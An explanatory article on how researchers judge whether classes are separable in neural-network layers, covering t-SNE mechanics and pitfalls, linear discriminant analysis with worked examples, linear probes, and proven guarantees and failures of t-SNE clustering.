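# Judging class separability in neural-network layers with t-SNE and linear discriminants

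## What it means for classes to be separable in a layer

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Researchers often ask at which layer classes, such as cats and dogs or true and false statements, become distinguishable. They commonly use two tools. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, draws a layer's internal state as a two-dimensional scatter plot. A linear classifier, such as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), places a flat boundary between the classes. Analysts fit the classifier to either the scatter plot or the internal state itself, and call the classes "separable" if the result is good. The word has several meanings, and a layer can be separable in one sense but not in another.

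### Layers and activation space

A network that classifies handwritten digits might have three layers. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The first layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies the 784 numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This last, non-linear step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The second layer has 30 units, which do the same with the 100 numbers from the first. The third has 10 units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest value. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts all the weights to improve the answers on labelled examples.

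An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. In a network whose three layers have 100, 30 and 10 units, an image of a 4 has three activation vectors. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point in that layer's activation space, which has 30 dimensions for the second layer. A thousand images give a thousand points in each space, and whether a layer distinguishes 4s from 9s depends on where the points for 4s lie relative to the points for 9s.

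Real networks are bigger. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used a digit classifier with four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each. Activation vectors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. Both networks' activation spaces have too many dimensions to view directly.

### Why researchers compare layers

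Some researchers want to find the layer where a distinction arises. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers at every layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B to detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in text. They then located the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. This was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. A criterion based on accuracy could well pick out other layers, so where a distinction arises depends on the measure used.

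Others need to choose a layer for a detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that classifiers on activations began as a diagnostic. Developers have since turned them into safety monitors, because reusing a network's own activations takes less computation than having a second language model read the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over all 32 layers of a model that selects the earliest layer to reach the highest score. For detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output), *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that the best layer varied with the model and the dataset, and that its median position was between 7 and 11 layers before the end in three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

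Comparing layers can also expose a failure of training. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) built a digit classifier with 128 layers, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained, but linear classifiers at each layer showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. This problem was not visible from the training error, which was falling.

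### Four meanings of "separable"

Two classes show cluster separation when points of one class lie closer to each other than to points of the other class. An example is a tight clump of red points and a tight clump of blue points on a sheet of paper, with a wide gap between them.

Two classes are linearly separable when a hyperplane has all points of one class on one side and all points of the other class on the opposite side. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a straight line. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) gives an equivalent definition: the convex hulls of the two classes do not intersect. In two dimensions, a class's convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. Separable classes need not form clusters. Suppose the red points fill a line 100 units long and the blue points fill a parallel line one unit above it. A straight line between them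 separates the classes perfectly. Yet two red points are on average about 33.3 units apart, and a red and a blue point about 33.4, so distances hardly reflect the classes.

A layer's operations also affect the two properties differently. Shrinking the long direction of those lines by a factor of 1,000 produces two tight clusters, but the ruler separated the points just as well before. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear map that sends different points to different points, with or without a shift, does not change whether classes are linearly separable. In the digit classifier, then, the weighted sums can create clusters, but only the non-linear step can make inseparable classes linearly separable.

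Some classes can be separated only by a curved boundary. If the red points lie in a disc and the blue points lie in a ring around it, a circle divides them but no straight line can, because a rubber band around the ring also encloses the disc. Ben-Shaul and Dekel tried linear classifiers on such circles and on two interlocking spirals, and the classifiers failed on both. Being separable by a curve is a weak property on its own, because a curve with enough wiggles can divide any two finite sets of points that have no point in common, even if the labels are random.

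A boundary between classes should be judged on new points, because it can separate the points used to fit it even when their labels are random. If three points in a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate them however they are labelled with two colours. But if the colours are random, that line will classify a fourth point correctly only half the time. Likewise, barring special alignments, a hyperplane in the 30-dimensional space of the digit classifier's second layer can separate 31 points under any labelling with two classes. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six text datasets at 28 layers each, and a flat boundary separated the points used for fitting without error in 152 of the 168 combinations. Since nearly every layer passes this test, it is little help in choosing between layers.

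A rule can also do well on new points when the classes overlap. For example, if the classes form two round, bell-shaped clouds whose centres lie 2.5 standard deviations apart, the line halfway between the centres classifies about 89% of new points correctly.

| Arrangement on paper | Distant clusters | Flat boundary | Curved boundary | Rule for new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clumps far apart | yes | yes | yes | yes |
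| Two long parallel lines | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Disc inside a ring | no | no | yes | yes, if curved |
| Four clumps on a square, opposite corners sharing a class | two per class | no | yes | yes, if curved |
| Three points with coin-toss colours | only by luck | yes | yes | no |
| Two overlapping clouds | no | no | only a contorted one | right about 89% of the time |

A pattern like the four-clump row occurs in practice. When Rauber and colleagues plotted a network's activations for photographs of house numbers, each digit formed two clusters, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background.

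Trained networks can also make classes easier to separate with flat boundaries before the classes form distinct clusters. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, examined ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, on 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. The accuracy of linear classifiers rose almost steadily from layer to layer, but a clustering method that used no labels found groups matching the 300 classes only at the very end of the network, where they appeared abruptly. Doimo attributes the difference to the labels, which allow a linear classifier to divide points even where they are spread evenly, whereas the clustering method needs sparse regions between dense ones.

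### Held-out data and chance level

The coin-toss example shows why analysts split their data into training data, which they use to fit a classifier, and held-out data, which they keep back to test it. According to *Cross-validation*, in the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score on those labels but be useless on anything new. When data are scarce, analysts use each example for both training and testing, in different rounds. In five-fold cross-validation, they cut the data into five parts and test on each part in turn after fitting on the other four. In leave-one-out testing, they hold back a single example each time.

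The network also had training data, so there are two training/test splits to track. Classes usually look better separated in the network's activations when the images are ones it was trained on. In the house-number plots, 71% of a point's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class when the images came from the network's training set, and 67% when they came from the test set.

An accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would reach. For equally common classes, the chance level is 50% with two classes, 10% with ten, and 0.1% with 1,000. As Alain and Bengio remark, a 1,000-class classifier that is wrong half the time is therefore still far better than guessing. When classes are unequal, the chance level can be much higher: if 90% of examples belong to one class, always naming that class scores 90%. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting AUROC, which has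 a chance level of 0.5 regardless of class proportions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other.

A linear classifier's near-chance score does not prove that the class information is absent. *PR-OPD* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict whether hindsight information given to a small Qwen3 model matched the current attempt or came from another one. They scored 79.4% at layer 14 and 70.1% at the last layer, but only 50 to 52% on features of the model's output. The paper warns against concluding that the output lacks the information, because the chosen features, their compression or the linear form of the classifier may have hidden it.

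### Three measurements

Any picture of a layer must reduce many dimensions to two. The oldest common method is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the plot. PCA does not use class labels. For the two parallel lines, the first direction runs along the lines, so a plot of that direction alone mixes red and blue completely. *CLUE* (2025) presents PCA plots of a language model's successful and failed attempts at problems, in which the two groups overlap in shallow layers and form compact clusters in the final ones. Despite the overlap, a flat boundary may already have existed in the shallow layers, in directions the plots left out.

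**Looking at a t-SNE embedding.** t-SNE arranges points so that near neighbours in activation space stay near neighbours, but it does not try to preserve the overall shape. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recommends it for checking whether images of one class cluster together. The algorithm does not use labels, so the analyst colours the points by class afterwards and judges the separation by eye. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, supports a classifier's score with such a plot for layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, in which true and false answers form visibly distinct groups. This kind of judgement depends on a stable picture, but *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) reports quite different t-SNE pictures for three consecutive rounds of training, even though the network itself had begun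 to settle. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) also says it is impossible to compare degrees of separability between projections of layers with different numbers of dimensions.

An analyst can measure **embedding accuracy**, rather than judge the plot by eye, by fitting LDA or another simple classifier to the points' two t-SNE coordinates and calculating the share it classifies correctly. Rauber and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that belong to its class. For handwritten digits, it was 89% on the raw pixels, 84% on the last hidden layer of an untrained network, and 98% on the same layer after training. Even the untrained network scored far above the roughly 10% expected from random placement. Because these scores are calculated from the plot, they also reflect any changes t-SNE made by pulling groups apart or breaking them up.

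A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's full activation vectors while the network stays unchanged. Its accuracy is the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly. Alain and Bengio found that probe error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU, the kind of step identified in Wei and colleagues' theorem. LDA can also serve as the probe. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) applies it to full word vectors with leave-one-out testing and includes t-SNE plots alongside the results. The paper treats LDA accuracy as a lower bound because the classes may differ in ways no flat boundary captures. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues count comparison across layers among the proper uses of probes.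 They add that high accuracy means a property can be read from the activations, but doesn't imply that later layers use it.

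## How activations become a t-SNE embedding and a discriminant score

To get an embedding accuracy for every layer of a network, an analyst repeats one procedure layer by layer. For the digit classifier with layers of 100, 30 and 10 units, it might run as follows:

1. Choose the inputs, for example 2,000 labelled images that the network did not see in training, 200 of each digit.
2. Run the images through the network and save one layer's activation vectors. The first layer gives a table with 2,000 rows and 100 columns. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so there the analyst must also choose a position, often the last token.
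3. Use PCA to reduce the columns to about 50. Layers with fewer than 50 units can skip this step.
4. Run t-SNE, which turns the table into one with 2,000 rows and two columns.
5. Fit LDA to the two columns and the labels, and calculate the share of points it classifies correctly, ideally by cross-validation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the next layer, with the same images and settings.

The PCA step is mostly a convenience. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) say that it speeds up distance calculations and removes some noise without distorting the distances much. They kept 30 components. In a layer with 4,096 units, 50 components may hold most of the variation or only a little of it, so PCA can affect a comparison between layers.

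Published versions differ mainly in how they score the embedding. *Identification of Antioxidant Proteins With Deep Learning From Sequence Information* feeds the two t-SNE coordinates of a network's output to a support vector machine, another kind of classifier. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) computes silhouette scores for t-SNE embeddings of hidden layers. *Machine-learning clustering of close-in exoplanet populations* (2026) applies a linear classifier to an embedding of planet data and reports a cross-validated accuracy of 89.6%. The F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses members of a class or includes outsiders, was only 0.714. This hints that the classifier did much worse on some classes than the accuracy suggests. The paper uses these figures only as a sanity check on the embedding.

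### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE first converts the distances between activation vectors into probabilities. For a point i, it centres a bell curve on i and asks how likely i would be to pick each other point j as a neighbour if the chance of a pick followed the height of the curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, σᵢ is the width of the curve around i, and the sum runs over all points k other than i.

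Suppose there are only four points on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at −2 and D at 3. A's neighbours B, C and D are at distances 1, 2 and 3. At those distances, the curve with a width of 1 has heights of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each height by the total gives A's neighbour probabilities: 81% for B, 18% for C and 1% for D.

The width differs from point to point, and the user does not set it directly. Instead, the user sets the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of H, where H is the entropy of the neighbour probabilities in bits:

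H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Perplexity is a smooth count of a point's effective neighbours. If a point's probability were split equally among k neighbours, with none for the rest, its perplexity would be exactly k. In the example, H is 0.79 and the perplexity is 1.72. If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, t-SNE adjusts the width of the curve until the perplexity reaches 2, which happens at a width of about 1.16. A's probabilities are then about 73%, 24% and just under 4%.

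If all the distances are ten times larger, so that A's neighbours lie at 10, 20 and 30, the search finds a width of about 11.6 and the probabilities stay exactly the same. The width adapts by design, because dense regions need narrower curves than sparse ones. But this also means that t-SNE discards the scale of each neighbourhood before it places any points on the plot.

Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities and used 40 in their own experiments. The example code in *Introduction to Computer Vision* defaults to 15. With 200 images per digit, all these values give each point fewer effective neighbours than its class has members.

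Neighbour probabilities need not be mutual: an outlier has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may have many closer ones. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points, n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

In the example, B also has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and A is the closest of them. The joint probability for A and B is therefore (0.727 + 0.727) / 8, or about 0.18. Averaging also gives even a remote outlier a minimum total probability. Without that minimum, the outlier's position on the plot would hardly affect the result.

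### Arranging the points in the plane

t-SNE next needs a measure of similarity on the plot. It uses a Student-t curve, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹

Here rᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j on the plot, and the sum runs over all pairs of different points.

The slow fall-off addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, so a point can have very many moderately distant neighbours, whereas doubling the radius of a disc in the plane multiplies its area by only four. A plot that reproduces the small distances accurately therefore doesn't have enough room for the moderate ones. SNE, the forerunner of t-SNE, used a bell curve on the plot too, and its many weak attractions squeezed the points together in the middle and closed the gaps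 between groups.

The Student-t curve makes room on the plot by placing moderately distant points far apart. Similarity falls to 1% of its maximum when two points are about 2.1 units apart on an SNE plot, compared with about 9.9 units on a t-SNE plot. Some of the white space between groups on a t-SNE plot therefore comes from this curve.

The algorithm then looks for the arrangement whose similarities q best match the probabilities p. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

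C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This measure penalizes the two kinds of error very differently. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.1, but the plot puts them so far apart that q = 0.01. The pair adds 0.23 to the mismatch. If a more distant pair has p = 0.01 and the plot puts them so close together that q = 0.1, the pair's own term is −0.023. This error increases the mismatch only indirectly, because the values of q must add up to one and other pairs now get less. t-SNE therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together over keeping distant points at the right distance.

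t-SNE searches for a good arrangement in small steps. Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if they are too far apart for their probability (p greater than q) and pushes them apart if they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton started all points at random positions around the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction, and ran 1,000 steps.

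For the first 50 steps, they also multiplied every p by four, which they call early exaggeration. Since the values of q still add up to one, nearly all of them are too small to match the enlarged p values, and the attraction between close neighbours dominates. Groups contract into tight clumps with empty space around them, so the clumps can move past each other into better positions. When the exaggeration ends, the clumps expand but mostly stay where they are.

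The search is not guaranteed to find the best arrangement. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) explain in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that it returns a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change can improve. Different random starts can lead to different minima. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little between runs, but two arrangements can match the probabilities equally well and still put the groups in different places. Many analysts now start from the first two principal components instead of random positions, which makes the plot reproducible and preserves more of the large-scale layout.

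### Why sizes, gaps and positions carry little information

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two artificial clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. The two looked about the same size on the t-SNE plots. The worked example with A, B, C and D shows why this happens, since a point's neighbour probabilities stay the same when all its distances grow tenfold. A class that forms a small cluster on the plot may therefore be spread out in activation space, and a cluster that shrinks from one layer to the next does not show that the network has drawn the class together.

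The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are hardly more reliable. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the plot showed this difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When they increased the clusters to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference well. This happens because a point whose effective neighbours all lie in its own cluster gives almost no probability to any other cluster, near or far. Raising the perplexity can help, but the value needed depends on cluster size, and real data usually have clusters of many sizes.

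A t-SNE plot can show clumps that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clumps. With a perplexity of 30, the points spread out evenly, which better reflects the original distribution. Such clumps would not normally produce a high embedding accuracy, because they are unrelated to the class labels. But they can mislead someone who looks at the plot without class colours, or who takes two clumps within a class to be real subtypes.

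The same data can also look different from run to run. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot (a closed loop tied in three dimensions) with a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed apart from rotations and reflections. Rotating or reflecting the whole plot doesn't change the mismatch, because the mismatch depends only on the distances between points. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning of their own.

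This makes plots of different layers hard to compare, since each layer needs its own t-SNE run. *HiProbe-VAD* (2025), which describes a detector for unusual events in video, shows plots of layers 0, 20 and 31 of a multimodal language model side by side. Normal and anomalous clips separate better at layer 20 than at layer 0, and mix again at layer 31. The mixing of colours in these plots is much stronger evidence than a wider gap or a tighter cluster would be, because it depends on which points are neighbours.

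t-SNE can preserve mixing and nesting quite well. Wattenberg and colleagues put a cluster of 75 points in 50 dimensions inside another cluster 50 times as spread out. The plot at perplexity 30 showed one group surrounding the other, although it greatly exaggerated the size of the inner one. A viewer would see at once that the two groups differ, but LDA would not separate them well on the same plot because it depends on the difference between the groups' centres, which nearly coincide.

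### How linear discriminant analysis draws its boundary

LDA uses the mean of each class, the share of points in each class, and a single covariance matrix that describes how points scatter around their class means. Pooling the scatter of all classes into this matrix assumes that the classes all have the same shape and orientation, and this assumption makes the boundary flat.

Take eight points in a plane, four red and four blue:

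| Class | Points (x, y) | Mean | 2x − y for each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 6), (6, 6) | (3, 3) | 0, 6, 0, 6 |
| Blue | (4, 0), (7, 0), (7, 6), (10, 6) | (7, 3) | 8, 14, 8, 14 |

The means have the same height and are 4 apart horizontally. Assigning each point to the nearer mean puts the boundary at x = 5 and misclassifies two of the eight points, the red one at (6, 6) and the blue one at (4, 0). Both classes slant upwards to the right, which a vertical boundary does not account for.

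LDA corrects for it. To get the pooled covariance S, subtract from each point the mean of its own class, add up the squares and products of the differences over both classes, and divide by the number of points minus the number of classes, here 8 − 2 = 6. The result is a variance of 6 in x, a variance of 12 in y, and a covariance of 6 between them. The direction that LDA uses is

w = S⁻¹ (m_blue − m_red)

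which in this case is (4/3, −2/3). Only the direction matters, so (2, −1) will do just as well, and each point's score is 2x − y. The point midway between the means, (5, 3), scores 7. The decision rule is therefore to call a point blue if 2x − y is greater than 7 and red if it is less. As the last column of the table shows, this classifies all eight points correctly.

The rule would do less well on new points. It would classify about 88% of them correctly if the classes were normally distributed with these means and this covariance.

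With more than two classes, LDA calculates a score for each class k and chooses the highest:

score(k) = x·S⁻¹m_k − ½ m_k·S⁻¹m_k + ln(share of class k)

The last term favours common classes, and for two equally common classes the formula reduces to the rule above.

LDA's w can also be found by maximising Fisher's ratio, which compares how far apart the classes are along a direction with how widely each class spreads along it. For two classes, the ratio is the squared difference between the class means divided by the pooled variance, both measured along that direction. Along the horizontal axis, it is 4² / 6, or 2.67. Along (2, −1), the means are 8 apart and the variance is 12, so the ratio is 64 / 12, or 5.33, the highest value for any direction. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) explains that the same principle yields at most K − 1 directions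 for K classes.

Analysts sometimes report the ratio itself. *TRINITY* (2025) found that the scatter between classes was about two to three times the scatter within them in the hidden states of a small language model. Conventions vary, so these ratios are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. In the example, replacing the squared difference between the two class means with their variance around the midpoint would reduce the ratio from 5.33 to 1.33.

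Simpler measures can resemble Fisher's ratio but behave differently. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks concepts through the layers of language models by dividing the distance between class means by the total spread within classes, regardless of direction. According to the paper, this is not Fisher's criterion, and two layers with equal values can differ in how separable the classes are. In the worked example, exchanging the two variances, so that x has 12 and y has 6, leaves the total spread at 18 but halves the best Fisher's ratio from 5.33 to 2.67, because more of the spread now lies along the line between the means.

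Unlike t-SNE, LDA uses the labels, so the separation it produces can come from the fitting itself. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) used LDA to reduce vectors representing exam-style questions to six coordinates. The silhouette score by subject was 0.94 on these coordinates and nearly zero on the original vectors. The paper notes that the same labels were used to find the coordinates and to score them, so the 0.94 describes the fitted structure. Fitting LDA to two t-SNE coordinates leaves far less room for such overfitting than fitting it to a layer with more units than there are examples. But a covariance matrix fitted to a t-SNE plot describes the shapes that t-SNE gave the clusters, which may have little to do with how the classes spread in activation space.

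### Standard t-SNE has no rule for new points

Once LDA has estimated the class means and covariance, it can classify points that were not used to fit it. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* fits LDA to cells from donors 1 to 16 and applies the result unchanged to cells from donors 17 to 31. The leave-one-out tests in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* rely on the same property. LDA identified the part of speech of 96% of the words from their 300-dimensional vectors, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common one. It classified 94% of the gerunds correctly from the full vectors, even though gerunds and nouns overlap on the paper's t-SNE plot.

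t-SNE offers nothing comparable. Its output is a list of positions for the points it was given, not a formula that turns an activation vector into a position. If an analyst embeds the training points first and the test points in a separate run, the islands may land in entirely different places, and a boundary from the first plot means nothing on the second. So the analyst has to embed training and test points together and split them only afterwards, when fitting LDA.

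Cross-validation on a t-SNE plot holds points back from LDA but not from t-SNE. This does not leak the labels, because t-SNE does not use them. But the test points still affect where the training points end up, because they take up some of the training points' neighbour probability and attract and repel them in the plot. Without a few hundred of the test points, the training points would settle in different positions. The resulting accuracy describes how well the classes separate in one arrangement of one set of points, and does not estimate how well a detector would work on new inputs.

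In one of the earliest measurements of embedding accuracy, van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by giving each point the label of its nearest neighbour, with ten-fold cross-validation. The error was 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions and 5.13% on the t-SNE plot. The plot is computed from the pixels, so it cannot add information about the digits. The error probably fell because a point's position on the plot depends on its whole neighbourhood, so an odd-looking 4 whose nearest neighbour in the original data is a 9 can still end up among the 4s. When t-SNE is used to measure a layer, embedding accuracy can therefore exceed the accuracy of the same classifier on the layer's activations.

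t-SNE can be extended with a rule for placing new points. Van der Maaten and Hinton planned a version in which a neural network learns to turn input vectors into plot positions. A simpler method finds a new point's ten or so nearest neighbours among the original points and places it at their median position on the plot. This works if the original set contains similar points, but an input unlike any of them still gets a position, possibly a convincing one in the middle of a cluster. With either method, accuracy on new points also depends on how good the added rule is.

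### When one class forms several islands

t-SNE often splits a class into several clusters. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* shows a t-SNE plot of handwritten digits in which 2s with a loop and 2s without one form separate clusters, with a cluster of 7s between them. In van der Maaten and Hinton's plot of face photographs, some people's ten pictures split into two groups, usually because the head direction or expression differed.

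LDA handles such classes badly because it summarises each class by one mean. The mean of the two clusters of 2s falls somewhere between them, which in this plot is where the 7s are. The 2s and 7s may well have a flat boundary between them in the original 784 dimensions, even if no straight line can divide them on the plot.

The exclusive-or layout shows how much the discriminant score depends on where t-SNE places the islands. It is named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Four clusters of 100 points each, with a standard deviation of 1, are centered on the corners of a square with sides of 10. The clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 10) are red, and those at (10, 0) and (0, 10) are blue.

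LDA performs at chance in this plane. Both class means lie at (5, 5), so LDA has no basis for choosing a direction. In a real sample, the means would differ slightly by accident, and LDA would draw a line roughly through the centre of the square. But every point has a counterpart of the same colour on the opposite side of the centre. Any line through the centre separates the two and classifies only one of them correctly, so the accuracy is 50%.

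Next, run t-SNE on the same 400 points with a perplexity of 30. Each point finds its effective neighbours within its own cluster of 100. With a width of 1, which is generous here, the bell curve's height at a distance of 10, the nearest corner, is about 2 × 10⁻²². At the opposite corner, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Next to the heights within a cluster, both are practically zero. The probabilities therefore hold four groups together but contain almost no information about which groups belong next to each other. The starting positions largely decide that, and LDA's accuracy changes with them:

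| Layout of the islands on the plot | Red islands | Blue islands | LDA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour on opposite corners | (0, 0), (10, 10) | (10, 0), (0, 10) | 50% |
| One red island low between the blues | (0, 0), (0, 12) | (−10, −3), (10, −3) | 75% |
| Same colour side by side | (0, 0), (0, 10) | (10, 0), (10, 10) | 100% |

If t-SNE starts from the original coordinates or their principal components, the islands tend to stay where they were, and LDA remains at chance. If a random start leaves the two red islands on the same side, LDA scores 100% on classes that no straight line could divide in the original plane. If the four islands always ended up on the corners of a square, with every assignment equally likely, the red islands would be diagonally opposite one time in three, and LDA would separate the classes perfectly the other two times.

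In the 75% layout, if each island has a radius of 1, a horizontal line at a height of −1.5 would separate the colours completely. But LDA puts its line halfway between the class means, at 1.5, and misclassifies the whole lower red island. Embedding accuracy can therefore be low because of how LDA chooses its line, even when another line would separate the classes.

Real activation spaces have many more than two dimensions, so the opposite error is also likely. If the four clusters sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. The classes are then linearly separable whichever two clusters are red. But t-SNE has to place the clusters in a plane, where the red ones may still land on opposite corners of a square. LDA on the plot would then score 50%, although a linear probe in the full space could score 100%.

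A classifier that uses only nearby points avoids this dependence on placement. In all three layouts in the table, nearly every point's nearest neighbours share its colour, so a nearest-neighbour score would be close to 100% each time and would vary less than the LDA score between random starts. But it measures whether neighbouring points share a class, not whether the classes are linearly separable. It would also be close to 100% for the exclusive-or clusters in their original plane, which no straight line can separate.

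## What has been proved about t-SNE embeddings

Mathematicians have studied whether t-SNE plots show the clusters in the data, and whether the clusters in a plot exist in the data. Someone who judges a layer by its plot needs an answer to the second question. Mathematicians partly answered the first, for clusters that are far enough apart, several years before they addressed the second.

### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

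Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies all neighbour probabilities by a constant. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Any two points in the same cluster have at least a tenth of the joint probability they would have if every point divided its neighbour probability equally among its own cluster.
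- The product of the exaggeration factor and the step size is neither too small nor too large. The usual values, 12 and 200, satisfy this for up to about 20,000 points.
- All points start very close together, within 0.01 of the origin in each direction.

Under these conditions, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the plot until it fits into a small ball. The ball is smaller when the cluster's points assign less probability to other clusters.

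The theorem does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by tracking the centre of each cluster. A random start puts the centres slightly apart. Nearly all the attraction acts between points of the same cluster, so the points move towards their centre. The centre itself hardly moves, so the clusters stay separate.

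The proof requires most squared distances within a cluster to be close to one typical value, and squared distances between clusters to exceed that value by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. For example, with 2,000 points, a typical squared distance of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, no two points in a cluster may have a squared distance below 0.91, and each point needs at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of 1. Points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least 1.76.

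The t-SNE settings are also unusual. Arora and colleagues recommend a perplexity of roughly the cluster size. For k clusters and n points, the exaggeration factor must be much larger than k²√n ln n but much smaller than n. With ten clusters, no such factor exists until n reaches the millions. The theorem describes what happens as datasets grow, and does not directly cover a plot of 2,000 digits made with an exaggeration factor of 12.

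A cluster counts as visible in this theorem if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster. Arora and colleagues point out that two long parallel lines fail this test, even though a person would see two groups. The guarantee therefore concerns cluster separation, not flat boundaries. Another of their results covers two round, bell-shaped classes with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. t-SNE makes the tighter class almost entirely visible, yet no flat boundary would classify new points from these classes well.

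*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) summarises a proof by Cai and Ma that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase approximates spectral clustering, a method that groups points using a table of their pairwise similarities. If the data are only weakly clustered, this phase must stop early or it can create false clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger, who noticed the same connection, warn against using spectral clustering and t-SNE to confirm each other's results. If the two methods do nearly the same thing, their agreement adds little evidence.

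### Clustered data that t-SNE does not show as clusters

The guarantees say nothing about data that break their conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found five real datasets whose clusters do not appear on the plot:

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 9 | one diamond made of many small groups |
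| Engine data from a 2001 competition | 126,701 | 22 | one diamond made of many small groups |
| Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | one diamond made of many small groups |
| Cell measurements | 1,000,000 | 17 | nearly a single ball |
| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | a "hairball" |

Yang and colleagues sorted the table of neighbour similarities by cluster to show that these data do have clusters. High similarities were concentrated in blocks along the diagonal, so points mostly had neighbours from their own cluster. The t-SNE embedding did not show these clusters, even though it was computed from the same similarities.

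On the three smallest datasets, t-SNE did not reveal the main clusters at perplexities from 10 to 150, with curves that had thinner tails than the usual Student-t curve, or with two other optimisation algorithms. The other algorithms often found arrangements that matched the neighbour probabilities better, but these showed the clusters no more clearly. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, although its arrangements scored worse on t-SNE's measure of mismatch. The problem therefore seems to be the measure that t-SNE minimises, which a longer or better search would not fix.

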